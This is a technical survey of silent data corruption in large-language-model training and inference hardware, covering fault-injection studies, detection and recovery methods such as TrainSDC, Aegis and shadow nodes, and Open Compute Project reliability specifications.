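Yu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Failure Behavior of Large Language Model Training Workloads*, studied transient faults, which occur once and do not return. They inserted errors into the forward pass, the gradients and the values that the training method stores between steps. According to Tyagi and colleagues, the study covered more than 300,000 runs and over 5,000 hours of computing.

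These totals come to about a minute of computing per run if the hours are close to 5,000, compared with an hour and a half in LLM-PRISM. Short runs can show whether training crashes or recovers after a single error, and doing many of them lets researchers compare many places where an error could occur. They cannot show the effects of a defective GPU that keeps making errors for weeks, or damage that takes thousands of steps to appear.

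### Does training heal itself?

The experiments support the idea that training absorbs hardware errors when the effect is measured in the loss, but not when it is measured in the weights. Many engineers expect training to absorb these errors because it already involves randomness, later steps can correct earlier mistakes, and averaging dilutes an error from one device.

To test the effect of small errors, Zheng and colleagues changed 10% of the values in a training run by either 1% or 10%. The loss initially differed from normal by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training continued. In another test, switching a job from 64 to 128 healthy GPUs changed the loss more than a defective GPU did. A normal loss curve is therefore weak evidence that the hardware is healthy.

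After an error changes a model's weights, further training can bring the loss back down without restoring the original weights. Suppose a model multiplies two weights to produce its output, which should be 6. Training without errors has reached weights of 2 and 3. An error then changes the 2 to 2.4, so the output becomes 7.2. Further training in small steps brings the output back to 6, but with weights of about 2.14 and 2.80. The gradient shows only how to reduce the loss from the current weights, and contains no information about their values before the error.

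On Amazon's faulty nodes, the loss stayed normal while the weights drifted away from those of the healthy run. In LLM-PRISM, the weights also drifted further as training continued at error rates of 0.01 and above, but the difference stayed close to zero at 0.005 and below. The result at low error rates fits poorly with Amazon's, in which even rare errors led to rapid drift. Differences in the models, length of training and plotting scale may all have contributed to this discrepancy.

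The effects of large errors can fade too, partly because of gradient clipping, a common safeguard that shortens any gradient above a set length. Suppose the correct gradient is (0.6, 0.8), with length 1, and an error turns it into (0.6, 800). Clipping it to length 1 gives about (0.00075, 1). The step is no longer too large, but it barely changes the first weight. One such step does little damage, but a defect that causes one every few steps can stop the model from learning.

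Models also take time to recover from a jump in the loss. Jumps midway through fine-tuning did no lasting harm on some of Amazon's nodes, but the jump near the end on Node 6 ruined the model. An operator who sees a late jump should return to an earlier checkpoint rather than wait for the loss to recover.

Training on healthy hardware with a different random order also leads to different weights, so a difference in the weights matters only if the model performs worse. In the Amazon fine-tuning tests, 88 of 90 models had roughly normal accuracy.

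LLM-PRISM's results are less reassuring. The researchers tested the larger GPT-2 models on filling in missing words in children's stories and on working out what a pronoun refers to. Some models scored lower than the healthy ones even though their perplexity was close to normal. Part of this difference may be ordinary variation between runs, which the Amazon team measured by changing the order of the data. Constant errors throughout a model's training may also do more harm than errors during a short period of fine-tuning.

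The Amazon researchers judged the models they trained from scratch only by loss and weights, not by performance on tasks, so it is still unknown whether real defects leave hidden weaknesses in such models.

### What real and artificial faults can each show

| Study | Faults | Number of runs | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* | Real, on 15 nodes | 15 long pre-training runs and 90 fine-tuning runs | Few nodes, all of which had failed routine tests |
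| Amazon follow-up | Real, on 12 nodes | Up to 12 for each setup | The same |
| Tyagi and colleagues | Simulated, one per run | 7,664 | Small models and assumed error rates |
| Yu and colleagues | One-off errors | Over 300,000 | Very short runs |

The advantage of the Amazon studies is that researchers could observe the effects of defects instead of guessing them. But the studies include only defects that the cloud provider's tests could find. Standard diagnostics missed most of the defective GPUs at ByteDance, so the sample may leave out many kinds of defect. The published version of *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* adds that the team had no physical access to the hardware, so they could not connect an error pattern to a particular circuit or to conditions such as temperature.

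Both Amazon studies trained each model on a single node. In a large run, one faulty node would compute only a small part of each gradient, and averaging would weaken most of its errors. The experiments may therefore overstate the harm from ordinary errors, but they may also understate the danger from NaNs, which averaging does not weaken.

Injecting errors lets researchers change one condition at a time and repeat tests freely, but the injected errors may not resemble real ones. Lei and colleagues repeated a matrix multiplication 920,000 times on a defective GPU. The correct result was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU sometimes returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. In a format with eight exponent bits, changing the correct result to infinity requires flipping at least five of them, so an experiment that flips one random bit in the result would never produce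 this error.

LLM-PRISM's patterns are more realistic because they come from the design of an actual GPU. However, they only model points in a circuit stuck at 0 or 1, while a slow circuit may fail only with certain data or at certain temperatures. The researchers imitate such defects by making the errors appear at random, which does not reproduce the bursts the Amazon team observed.

Chance is a bigger problem for experiments on real hardware. Lei and colleagues also trained a small language model 50 times with identical settings on a defective GPU, and the loss differed from normal in only one run. The Amazon fine-tuning study reports one result for each node and task. If the team had repeated all 90 runs, Node 6 might have produced two good models, and a node that looked harmless might have ruined one.

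## Tests of protections for AI training and inference

Some protections for AI training and inference repeat a calculation and compare the results exactly, which can reveal even a tiny error. Others check for numbers that are unusually large or change suddenly. These usually need less computing but miss errors that look like normal variation.

### Deterministic replay and what determinism costs

In deterministic replay, a system repeats a training step under conditions in which healthy hardware must give bit-identical results. Google used this method for its first Gemini models and also tested idle and standby machines. For the Gemini 2.5 models, one program oversaw all the chips and used checksums of each chip's intermediate results to find the source of any difference. Google repeated so few steps that the repeats themselves added little computing time.

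Comparing two runs can miss a chip that makes the same mistake in both. ByteDance's SDCHunter avoids this problem by comparing results from different groups of GPUs.

Estimates of how much determinism slows computation vary widely. ByteDance found almost no slowdown, but *DASH* (2026) reports that determinism can reduce the speed of one operation, the backward pass of attention, by up to 37.9% in FlashAttention-3, a widely used program. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports a reduction of up to 25% in the newer FlashAttention-4. In the backward pass, many groups of threads contribute to the same gradient. Normally the GPU adds their contributions as they arrive, but a deterministic version adds them in a fixed order, so some groups have to wait.

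These losses apply to only part of a training step. An operation that loses 37.9% of its throughput takes 1.61 times as long, so if it normally takes a tenth of the step, the whole step takes about 6% longer. *DASH* recovered some of the loss through better scheduling, which made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times as fast. ByteDance wrote its own deterministic versions of some operations, which may partly explain why it measured so little slowdown.

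### What Meta runs and what it proposes

Meta says in its 2025 engineering post that Fleetscanner, Ripple and Hardware Sentinel run throughout its fleet, including on AI hardware. It also describes eight further methods for AI that it says it uses in its infrastructure, including saving frequent checkpoints, searching for the faulty node, doing short training runs with known answers, clipping gradients and repeating steps on shadow nodes.

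The post gives no detection rate or measured overhead for any of the eight, and it is unclear how widely Meta uses each one. Its description of shadow nodes, for example, mostly covers the large changes they would require. *Resilient AI*, a set of Meta slides by Rabinovitsj, gives separate support for the known-answer runs by including one in the checks that machines go through before a training job.

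Other ideas in Meta's post are clearly proposals, including chips with better built-in tools for finding faults throughout their lives and software that can reach the same correct result with different instructions.

### Repeating random steps on shadow nodes

Shadow nodes are extra machines that repeat randomly chosen training steps from the same checkpoint as the live machines. If the results differ, training halts. Engineers then investigate only the machines involved, while the rest continue training with replacements. Meta warns that this requires major changes to the training method, more data movement and additional hardware.

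Random checks find frequent errors much faster than rare ones. Suppose a defective node corrupts one step in 100, and shadow nodes repeat one in 100 of its steps. On average, the shadow nodes will repeat a corrupted step only once in 10,000 steps.

*SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) describes a similar method that uses the model copies already in the job. One published setup for Meta's largest Llama 3 model had 128 copies of each part. SCOUT gives several copies the same input, compares short signatures of their results and flags any copy that disagrees with a strict majority. To limit the extra work, it checks only a sample of layers at a time.

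### Frequent checkpoints and the search for a faulty node

Saving checkpoints more often reduces the work lost after a failure. If training saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, a failure at a random time wastes 500 steps on average. Saving one every 100 steps reduces that to 50. Meta saves checkpoints more often to isolate the source of a NaN more quickly.

A checkpoint can contain corrupted weights, so SCOUT certifies one only after its replays have covered the relevant calculations without a mismatch. If the newest checkpoint is not certified, training returns to the latest certified one.

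Meta describes a binary search for the source of a NaN, in which engineers run a few training steps on smaller and smaller parts of the cluster. A job on 16,384 GPUs, with eight in each server, uses 2,048 servers, so 11 halvings narrow the search to one server.

The search is much less reliable if the error does not occur every time. Suppose it appears in half of the tests that include the faulty server. If engineers test one half of the remaining servers and take a pass as proof that the fault is in the other half, they have a 75% chance of choosing correctly in each round, but only a 4% chance of being right in all 11. Testing both halves, and repeating the round if both pass, avoids these mistakes but takes 22 rounds on average.

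Meta says that when errors do not produce NaNs, the results of such a search vary with the training data and the cluster size.

An earlier ByteDance system, by Wan and colleagues, needs only two rounds to find a faulty machine. It treats the machines as a grid and replays training on each row, then on each column. If row 3 and column 5 fail, the faulty machine is the one in both. The method also depends on the error occurring in both rounds.

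### Short known-answer training runs

Meta also tests machines by training a known working model for a few steps and checking for NaNs or diverging gradients. It calls this "deterministic training", although the test isn't meant to make the real job repeatable. Meta acknowledges that the method verifies the hardware only for one set of inputs and values.

Even a suitable test can miss a defect that is active only some of the time. One of ByteDance's defective GPUs had one abnormal run in 50, which suggests a 2% chance of revealing the fault in each run. At that rate, it would take 149 runs to reach a 95% chance of finding it.

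### What gradient clipping does and does not prevent

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) tested training without gradient clipping in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, a study from the Technical University of Berlin. One enormous gradient stopped a model from learning. The training method, a version of Adam, divides each weight's change by a number based on that weight's past squared gradients. When this number became infinite, the changes fell to zero.

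With clipping, training continued, but the loss still rose temporarily after errors. The researchers also found that clipping erases the whole gradient if its length is infinite. Clipping multiplies the gradient by the maximum allowed length divided by the actual length, and this multiplier is zero when the actual length is infinite. Adam then changes the weights using only its average of earlier gradients. In a large run, one defective accelerator could waste all the others' work on that step.

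Meta's version limits individual values and replaces NaNs with the largest or smallest value allowed. This keeps training going, but Meta notes that it can leave partial errors in the results.

### The Berlin study: watching the size of updates

Altenbernd and colleagues trained models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights, based on Meta's LLaMA, on a single healthy GPU. They inserted faults by flipping a bit in the input to a matrix-multiplication instruction and restoring it afterwards. In their tests of individual bits, only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect on the loss. Errors did much more harm in the backward pass than in the forward pass.

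The loss rose with the frequency of the faults. After 1,000 steps, the smallest model had a loss of 4.30 without faults, 4.33 with faults in one step in 100, 4.77 with faults in one step in ten, and 7.38 with faults in every step. With faults in one step in 1,000, the loss was normal.

The researchers then designed a detector based on how much each step changes the weights. For each group of weights, it calculates the typical size of the changes (their root mean square), and it uses the largest of these figures as the update size. A healthy run's update size usually changes little from one step to the next. The detector raises an alarm if:

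**Change in update size > μ / (α × √G)**

Here μ is the average change during the warm-up, α is a sensitivity setting and G is the increase in the gradient's length since the previous step. The researchers set α to 0.05, so if the gradient's length rises by 4, the alarm threshold is μ / (0.05 × 2), or ten times the average change. If it rises by 100, the threshold is twice the average. A gradient that has infinite length or contains NaNs also triggers an alarm.

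After an alarm, the system repeats the step. To test this, the researchers trained each model for 10,000 steps and inserted a fault every 100 steps on average. Each fault lasted one to five steps.

| Model size | Loss without faults | Loss with faults | Loss with faults and protection | Overhead of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 | 1.0% |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 | 0.5% |
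| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 | 0.6% |

Without protection, the faults set training back by about 3,000 to 4,000 steps, or 30 to 40 steps per fault. Repeating a corrupted step therefore takes much less computation than ignoring it. At this fault rate, repeating every corrupted step would mean running about 3% more steps.

The experiment favoured the detector because the researchers chose the most damaging faults and turned them off when repeating a step. A defective GPU might make the same error again, so a real system would sometimes need to repeat the step on another device.

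### TrainSDC: which errors last

TrainSDC, by Xia and colleagues, uses different protections for different parts of training. The researchers began by inserting errors into two small language models, with 124 million and 135 million weights. In 1% of steps, they flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 numbers on one GPU. They compared the largest increase in the loss with the increase that remained at the end.

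In the forward pass, errors in queries and keys did the most lasting damage. Attention compares a query from one word with keys from other words to calculate how much weight to give each of them. It then uses those weights to average their values, which carry the content. Errors in the values or in the feed-forward blocks caused larger jumps in the loss, but their effects faded sooner.

A small example shows why query and key errors are hard to notice. Suppose two words have scores of 2 and 0, which give them weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If their values are 5 and 3, the result is 4.76. An error that changes the first score to −1,000 moves all the weight to the second word, but the result is 3, which looks ordinary. An error that changes the first value from 5 to 5,000 makes the result about 4,400, which a simple check would catch.

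In the backward pass, the location of an error mattered less than the size of the gradient. A bfloat16 gradient of 2⁻²⁰ has the exponent bits 01101011. Flipping the bit worth 16 from 0 to 1 multiplies the gradient by 65,536. If the program first multiplies the gradient by 2¹⁵, its exponent bits become 01111010. The same flip now changes a 1 to a 0 and divides the gradient by 65,536, which does much less harm.

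TrainSDC combines three protections:

- **Recalculating queries and keys.** It calculates them twice and compares short fingerprints of the results.
- **Watching the signal's size.** In four layers, it measures how much attention and the feed-forward block change the size of the numbers passing through the model. It looks for a GPU that differs sharply from the others.
- **Scaling gradients.** It multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass and divides the gradients by the same amount before changing the weights.

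If either of the first two protections raises an alarm, the system discards the step's gradients and repeats the step. Scaling reduces the damage from an error but does not detect it. It does little against errors in the highest exponent bit, which stays 0 unless the scaled gradient is at least 2.

### How well TrainSDC worked

The main test used models with the designs of Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, on six GPUs. The researchers made 813 injections over 814 steps, corrupting either ten or 100,000 numbers each time. They also tested the Berlin method:

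| Model | Numbers corrupted each time | Perplexity increase, no protection | With the Berlin method | With TrainSDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 10 | 4.04 | 2.49 | −0.003 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 100,000 | Training failed | 1.25 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 10 | 5.43 | 3.24 | −0.001 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 100,000 | Training failed | 1.14 | 0.18 |

With ten corrupted numbers, the unprotected models finished training with losses 0.017 and 0.023 above normal. TrainSDC kept the increase below 0.001 in all four cases. It slowed training by 1.65% for the Llama model and 6.76% for the Qwen model.

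The Berlin method slowed training by 11% to 12% in this comparison, compared with the 1% its designers measured. Its calculations take about the same time however much data a step contains, so they slow smaller steps proportionally more. The steps here processed 48 pieces of text, versus 512 in the Berlin study, which may account for much of the difference.

TrainSDC achieved good results despite missing many of the injected errors. When ten numbers were wrong, it raised an alarm for 43% of the forward-pass injections on the Llama model and 41% on the Qwen model. With 100,000 wrong numbers, the shares rose to 86% and 78%. It caught every error injected directly into the queries and keys, but often missed errors in the attention scores and weights calculated from them. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 healthy steps.

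Tests of the separate parts also raise doubts about the emphasis on queries and keys. With ten corrupted numbers, recalculating the queries and keys reduced the Llama model's perplexity increase only from 4.04 to 4.00, while scaling the gradients reduced it to 0.07. Most of the damage from small errors in this test apparently came from the backward pass. With 100,000 corrupted numbers, only the full combination kept the perplexity close to normal.

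TrainSDC assumes that an error will not affect both calculations in the same way, which is reasonable for soft errors but less so for a defective chip. The researchers also turned off the errors when they repeated a step, as the Berlin team did. Their training runs were short, so the results are weak evidence about damage that builds up over months.

### Full duplication and locating the faulty GPU

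*SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reduces the slowdown from executing every operation twice. It uses the normal recalculation of discarded intermediate results as the second execution and does the remaining repeats while the GPU would otherwise be idle. In tests on up to 32 GPUs, SpareTrain slowed training by 3% to 14%. Its throughput was 12% to 35% higher than that of simple duplication.

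ByteDance's Aegis, by Lei and colleagues, also uses this repetition but checks only selected operations. A mismatch immediately identifies the faulty GPU, because the check compares that GPU's own results before the error can spread to other devices. In one case, the researchers traced the fault to the matrix circuits of a single execution unit, whose vector circuits gave correct results for the same inputs.

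In a separate test with ten training runs on each of eight defective machines, Aegis detected faults on all eight. No single type of check found all eight. In production, comparisons of repeated calculations found 12 of the 18 incidents, and checksums and related warnings found the other six. Checking all the selected operations, instead of only a sample as in production, slowed training by about 1.6% to 2.4% on average.

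Both systems can miss errors that repeat exactly on the same GPU. All the incidents that Aegis found were inconsistent, which suggests that repeating a computation often exposes errors. But Aegis is best at finding inconsistent errors, so its results can't be used to estimate how common consistent ones are. SDCHunter, which compares different GPUs, found some GPUs that failed in every replay.

### Why small persistent errors escape

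A detector that compares each step with the previous one can miss a constant error. Suppose the size of each update is normally 1.00, and the detector raises an alarm only if the size changes by at least 0.10 from one step to the next. A defect that increases the size to 1.05 causes a change of 0.05 when it begins and none afterward, so the detector never raises an alarm, even though every update from then on is wrong.

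Small errors can still add up. If an error moves a weight by 0.001 in the same direction in each of 10,000 steps, the total is 10 unless training corrects it. If the direction is random each time, the total is typically about 0.1, because most of the errors cancel out.

The Berlin rule has another gap when the gradient's length does not rise. G is then zero and the threshold becomes infinite, so no finite change in the update size can trigger an alarm. In the TrainSDC comparison, where errors occurred in almost every step, the Berlin method left more damage when ten numbers were wrong than when 100,000 were, because steps with the larger errors were easier to detect and repeat.

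Zheng and colleagues found that wrong values appeared inside a model well before the loss visibly changed. A detector that adjusts to recent measurements may come to treat a defect's effects as normal. Comparing GPUs with one another helps, but healthy GPUs also produce different results when they train on different data. Comparing exact results from the same data avoids this variation, so even a one-bit difference reveals an error.

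### Protecting models in use

Inference means using a trained model to produce answers. It has no later training steps or averaging to weaken an error, so a wrong result can go straight to the user.

Language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *FoldAttention* describes how they store the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache and read them again for each new token, to avoid recomputing them. If a defective GPU stores a wrong value for token 100 of a 1,000-token text, all 900 later tokens may depend on it. An error that directly changes only one token can also affect later ones, because the model generates each token based on those before it.

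Meta warns that a persistent fault can affect thousands of users and let outputs bypass privacy or integrity rules. Altenbernd and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sun and colleagues in which random bit flips significantly reduced the quality of language models' answers, and larger models were no more resilient than smaller ones.

Meta describes two protections that are particularly relevant to inference. One is to identify the layers where errors do the most harm and run them on better-protected hardware. This costs less than protecting every layer, but errors in the other layers can still affect the output.

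The other method records the normal range of each neuron's output and flags values outside it. If a neuron normally produces numbers between −2 and 2, the method would flag an output of 50 but miss an error that changed 0.5 to 1.5. Meta describes this method as resource-intensive and suggests applying it to a sample of requests.

Repeating a request on another accelerator can reveal smaller errors, but it roughly doubles the computation, and an exact comparison requires deterministic calculations. Recovery is simpler than in training because a bad answer does not change the model's weights. If nobody has acted on the answer yet, the operator can discard it and run the request again elsewhere.

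### Comparison of the protections

The overheads below come from different models and machines, so small differences between them mean little.

| Protection | Errors caught | Errors missed | Overhead | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic replay | Errors that recur or differ between runs | Errors that cause no alarm | 1.1% to 3.9% for SDCHunter; determinism may add more | Production use and injection |
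| Shadow nodes | Differences in the repeated steps | Errors in other steps | No published figure | Meta's description |
| Frequent checkpoints | None; they limit lost work | All, without another check | Time and storage for each save | Meta's description |
| Binary search | NaNs that recur in smaller clusters | Rare errors and those that need the full job | Machine time during the search | Meta's description |
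| Gradient clipping | Very large gradients | Small errors; an infinite gradient wastes the step | Little, and often already in use | Injection |
| Known-answer runs | Faults that the test triggers | Faults that need other data or occur rarely | Time before the job | Production use; repeated runs on one faulty GPU |
| Berlin method | Sudden, harmful updates | Small or steady errors | About 1%; 11% to 12% in a rival's test | Injection |
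| TrainSDC | Query and key errors; large changes in signal size | Many small forward-pass errors; identical repeated errors | 1.65% to 6.76% | Injection |
| SpareTrain | Differences between two executions | Errors that are the same in both | 3% to 14% | Tests on up to 32 GPUs |
| Aegis | Mismatches in selected operations | Errors in unchecked operations; identical repeated errors | 0.86% in production | Production use and real faulty hardware |
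| Protected layers for inference | Errors in the most vulnerable layers | Errors in other layers | No published figure | Meta's description |
| Monitoring neurons in inference | Outputs outside the normal range | Wrong outputs within the range | No published figure; Meta calls it costly | Meta's description |

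## Industry documents and standards from the Open Compute Project

Operators can protect their own software, but only manufacturers can change a chip's design or its factory tests. The two sides negotiate common rules through the Open Compute Project (OCP), a non-profit industry group that Facebook, Intel and Rackspace founded in 2011 to share hardware designs for data centres.

### What each side knows

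An operator sees how a chip fails during real work but doesn't know its circuit layout. The manufacturer knows the layout and can use test circuits inside the chip, but often can't run the workload that exposed the fault.

Sharing data with vendors can help reduce silent errors. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Strategies For Detecting Sources Of Silent Data Corruption*, Sriram Sankar, a director of engineering at Meta, says that test escapes caused a large percentage of the silent errors Meta first found. Meta gave its vendors data from the field, and the vendors and the companies that assemble the servers then fixed many of these faults by improving their tests. Many of the remaining errors come from marginal chips and from failures that develop over time. Sankar gives no numbers, and Google saw no clear improvement over four generations of processors, so it is hard to tell how much sharing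 data has helped.

### The Server Component Resilience workstream

OCP's working group on silent data corruption is the Server Component Resilience workstream. Its members are AMD, Arm, Google, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA. On 31 January 2024 it invited universities to propose research. *Computing's Hidden Menace* (Parthasarathy, 2024) lists the areas of interest: faster screening, software that detects or corrects errors, ways to measure how well tests cover a chip, and hardware protections.

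The workstream received 19 proposals and funded six, as announced in Open Compute Project's *OCP's Server Resilience Initiative*:

| Researchers | Subject |
|---|---|
| Adit Singh, Auburn University | Test escapes caused by extreme random variation in transistors |
| Krishnendu Chakrabarty, Arizona State University | Fault prediction and test generation using on-chip sensors and generative AI |
| Rashmi Vinayak, Carnegie Mellon University | Software that detects and corrects errors with coding theory |
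| Caroline Trippel, Stanford University, and Baris Kasikci, University of Washington | Tests and live checks based on how particular devices fail |
| Yanjing Li, University of Chicago | Diagnosis of failing AI accelerators |
| Dimitris Gizopoulos, University of Athens | Fast test programs designed with detailed processor models |

The money came as unrestricted gifts, but the companies chose the projects partly based on their own research needs. None of the six projects surveys defect rates across companies, which would require data that only operators and manufacturers have.

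Bharath Parthasarathy, whom the Open Compute Project names as a co-lead of the workstream, submitted the paper by Mitra and colleagues for online publication. The paper claims that test escapes exceed the industry's target tenfold, and it calls for new experiments on test methods that avoid the pitfalls of earlier industrial experiments.

OCP scheduled a talk on version 1.0 of its Server Resilience Specification for a conference in Santa Clara. The IEEE Computer Society's *RAS in Data Center Summit* gives the conference dates as 11 and 12 June 2024. Rabinovitsj lists the specification and the six awards as the latest steps in the industry's work on silent corruption.

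Outsiders have had little chance to follow this work. According to the workstream's public wiki page, Open Compute Project's *Hardware Management/Server Component Resilience*, OCP publishes all proposals and meeting minutes, but in April 2024 the page held no documents and listed the project's leaders as "Coming Soon!" A later OCP directory lists the workstream as "Semi-Private". The wiki page also includes a request that participants not submit confidential information. This is reasonable for a body that publishes its papers, but it excludes the defect rates and circuit layouts that companies regard as secret.

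### What operators ask of accelerator suppliers

A separate OCP specification shows in detail what large operators want. Engineers from Microsoft, Google and NVIDIA wrote it for GPUs and other accelerators. Bhimanadhuni, Maddukuri and colleagues, in *OCP GPU & Accelerator RAS Requirements*, explain that suppliers report errors in different ways, so operators have to adapt their software to each new product. RAS stands for reliability, availability and serviceability. Version 0.5 has these main requirements:

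| Requirement | What the supplier should provide | Can a buyer test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fault isolation | Error records that identify the part to replace | Yes, by creating an artificial error |
| Error reporting | Records in a common format, with the type and severity of each error | Yes, by reading the records |
| Error injection | A way to create memory and connection errors on request | Yes, by using it |
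| Crash data | A record of the system's state after a crash, tools to read it, and the cause of each reset | Partly, since the contents can vary |
| Screening tools | Tests for early defects, for use in factories and in data centres | Not against a standard, since there is no required detection rate |

The error-injection procedure is the most precise part of the specification. It uses Redfish, a standard interface for managing servers remotely, and works as follows:

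1. The operator finds the accelerator in Redfish's list of devices and looks up which errors it can create.
2. If the accelerator is locked, the operator requests a token from it and sends the token to the supplier. The supplier signs it and returns a file that unlocks only that device.
3. The operator requests an error, such as an uncorrectable error at a certain memory address.
4. The operator checks that the error counter has gone up and that the system has responded correctly.
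5. The operator locks the accelerator again by reinstalling its normal firmware.

The supplier must keep the signing service available 99% of the time, which allows about three and a half days of downtime a year.

The specification gives much less guidance on returning failed parts. Its designers complain that some slowly failing memory takes a long time to reach the threshold for return to the supplier, so the same machine keeps causing problems. They also want technicians to replace fewer parts in which no one finds a fault. But version 0.5 does not set a threshold for returns or require suppliers to report what they find in returned parts.

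### Why error reports do not solve the problem

The injected memory and connection errors in version 0.5 test whether hardware reports errors, so they do not test protection against silent corruption, which goes unreported. To test that protection, a buyer would need a command that makes, for example, a multiplier return a wrong number without reporting an error.

In their table of operators' problems, Bhimanadhuni and colleagues call silent corruption undetectable and ask for periodic "out-of-band" tests, which run through a separate management controller instead of the server's operating system. However, they do not define those tests, because the first version excludes hardware diagnostics and manufacturing.

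A common error format can still help indirectly. Google found about half of the defective machines in one server type by analysing crashes and other suspicious events. If all suppliers recorded such events in the same way, an operator could use one analysis program for its whole fleet. The specification proposes using the Common Platform Error Record, which server firmware already uses to pass error data to the operating system, and delivering the records through Redfish. An older event log system holds too little data and has no records for some newer types of connection.

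Some faults disappear before anyone can read the hardware's status. Meta describes "sticky" status values, which stay set after a brief fault has passed. These help only if the hardware detects the fault.

The management controller could also test the processor. According to ASSET InterTech's *Silent Data Corruption*, OCP server designs from 2017 already connected the controller to the processor's test port. But scan tests can need gigabytes of data, and sending one gigabyte through that port at a realistic 20 million bits a second takes 400 seconds, compared with eight seconds over a gigabit connection. ASSET InterTech, which sells such test systems, argues that they leave the processor free for customers' work. They probably free less processor time than this suggests, because a core cannot do other work while a scan test is using its storage cells.

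### The white paper on AI

Engineers from NVIDIA, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies also wrote an OCP white paper on silent corruption in AI systems. Semiconductor Engineering's *Ensuring AI Reliability* summarises it in an article that promotes chip monitors made by the company proteanTecs. By this account, the white paper attributes silent corruption to small timing errors, ageing and marginal defects that get past standard tests, and discusses several conditions that make it more likely:

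- Smaller transistors leave narrower safety margins.
- Chips change their voltage and clock speed to improve performance, which leaves less time for slow signals to arrive.
- More parallel work draws more current, which makes the supply voltage less steady.
- Heavy use gradually wears out transistors and connections.
- Several of these conditions can occur together, especially in AI accelerators, which often run close to their limits of power and temperature.

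Experiments support parts of this list. Heat raised error rates on some of Alibaba's processors, and ByteDance's researchers blamed wear for many of their GPU failures. But the list does not show how much each condition contributes. David Lerner of Intel, speaking on a 2023 conference panel quoted by Semiconductor Engineering, said that timing defects missed by tests were the biggest contributor and that there was little evidence of ageing.

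The white paper's warnings about training and inference closely resemble those in Meta's 2025 engineering post. Meta's engineers helped write the white paper, so it does not independently confirm the company's account.

The white paper has a section on open research questions and calls for new ways to detect silent errors. The article presents proteanTecs's monitors as the answer. The monitors measure the timing margins of millions of paths in a working chip and can trigger a change in voltage or clock speed when a margin becomes too small. This could prevent errors on a monitored path that slows down gradually. Sandeep Bhatia, who works on testing Google's TPUs, doubts that such measurements would have helped with the chips Google examined, because their defects were random and in a different place on every chip.

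### The chip makers' view of test cost

Engineers have been looking for ways to reduce the number of chips that pass testing but silently corrupt data to 10 per million, according to Semiconductor Engineering. Google's estimated rate of corrupting chips is 100 times that, and Alibaba's is about 36 times. Sankar Gurumurthy of AMD says manufacturers might eventually reach 10 per million by screening alone, but for now they also need to change chip designs. Intel's *Quality and reliability implications for the connected world* (2022) similarly calls for better manufacturing tests, more resilient designs and testing in the field.

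Chip makers are open to better tests but want each one to justify its cost. Gurumurthy argues that a new set of test patterns should find more truly bad chips than random patterns do. This is not guaranteed, because tests increasingly fit the fault model rather than the real defects when engineers pursue the last bit of coverage, as Jennifer Dworak of Southern Methodist University points out.

The cost of finding each defective chip can rise quickly as manufacturers add tests. Suppose an extra test costs $2 per chip, so testing a million chips costs $2 million. If it finds 500 defective chips, each one costs $4,000 to find. If a second test at the same price finds only 20 more, each of those costs $100,000. Tests can also reject good chips. If the second test wrongly failed one healthy chip in 1,000, the manufacturer would discard about 1,000 healthy chips to remove 20 defective ones.

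Harish Dixit of Meta, a large operator, accepts that longer tests raise costs and affect yield, the share of chips a manufacturer can sell, but says someone has to pay for silent errors at some point in a chip's life. Semiconductor Engineering reports that large operators are willing to pay for extra testing. Much of the remaining disagreement is therefore about which tests are worth buying.

Some improvements to testing need no new test programs. Intel's engineers found additional chips with defects linked to silent corruption when they lowered the supply voltage in system-level tests by as little as 10 millivolts. Singh's formula for gate delay helps explain why this small change can matter. Lowering the voltage by 10 millivolts makes a gate 25% slower if the supply exceeds a weak transistor's threshold by only 50 millivolts, but only 7% slower if the gate has a normal margin of 150 millivolts.

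Other methods are much more demanding. Electron beams can reveal poor connections during manufacturing, but a large NVIDIA chip has well over 100 billion contacts at the transistor level alone. PDF Solutions, which sells inspection equipment, suggests scanning only the areas with contacts, which make up less than 10% of a wafer. Manufacturers could also generate separate test patterns for different voltages, temperatures and manufacturing variations. Janusz Rajski of Siemens EDA, a chip-design software company, says the industry once considered this too expensive but now weighs cost against quality differently.

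Bhatia wants chips to check more of their own work, so that a defect triggers an alarm when it produces a wrong result. One option is a residue checker, which compares remainders, much like casting out nines. Lerner also supports more checking in hardware but warns that it involves trade-offs between performance and cost. These circuits take up space and power for as long as the chip is in use, unlike a factory test.

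Intel's explanation of its test tools to customers also fits poorly with Lerner's view that test escapes were a bigger problem than wear. ASSET InterTech quotes the company as saying that people may ask why it is "opening tools to find CPUs that wear out over time". Intel added that it was confident in the quality of its processors.

### Voluntary rules and private data

OCP's accelerator requirements are binding only if a buyer and a supplier agree to them, for example in a purchase contract. OCP provides the specification "as is", without warranty. Large operators have considerable power to insist on the requirements, but smaller customers may have to accept whatever a supplier offers.

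The specification's designers planned open-source software to check whether products comply. Under version 0.5, such software could check error injection and reporting, because an injected error should produce a particular record. Checking screening tools would need an agreed set of defective chips or a required detection rate.

OCP's newer documents focus on similar interfaces. *Hardware Management Architecture* (2026), an overview on an independent website, lists version 0.9 of a standard software interface for reliability functions and version 0.7 of requirements for CPUs. *GPU & Accelerator Management* (2026), from the same site, lists a final version 1.0 of the accelerator requirements, which may have closed some of the gaps in version 0.5. Neither overview names a supplier that has passed a compliance test. The second reports that Redfish still lacks a standard way to obtain GPU measurements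 and that suppliers' implementations vary.

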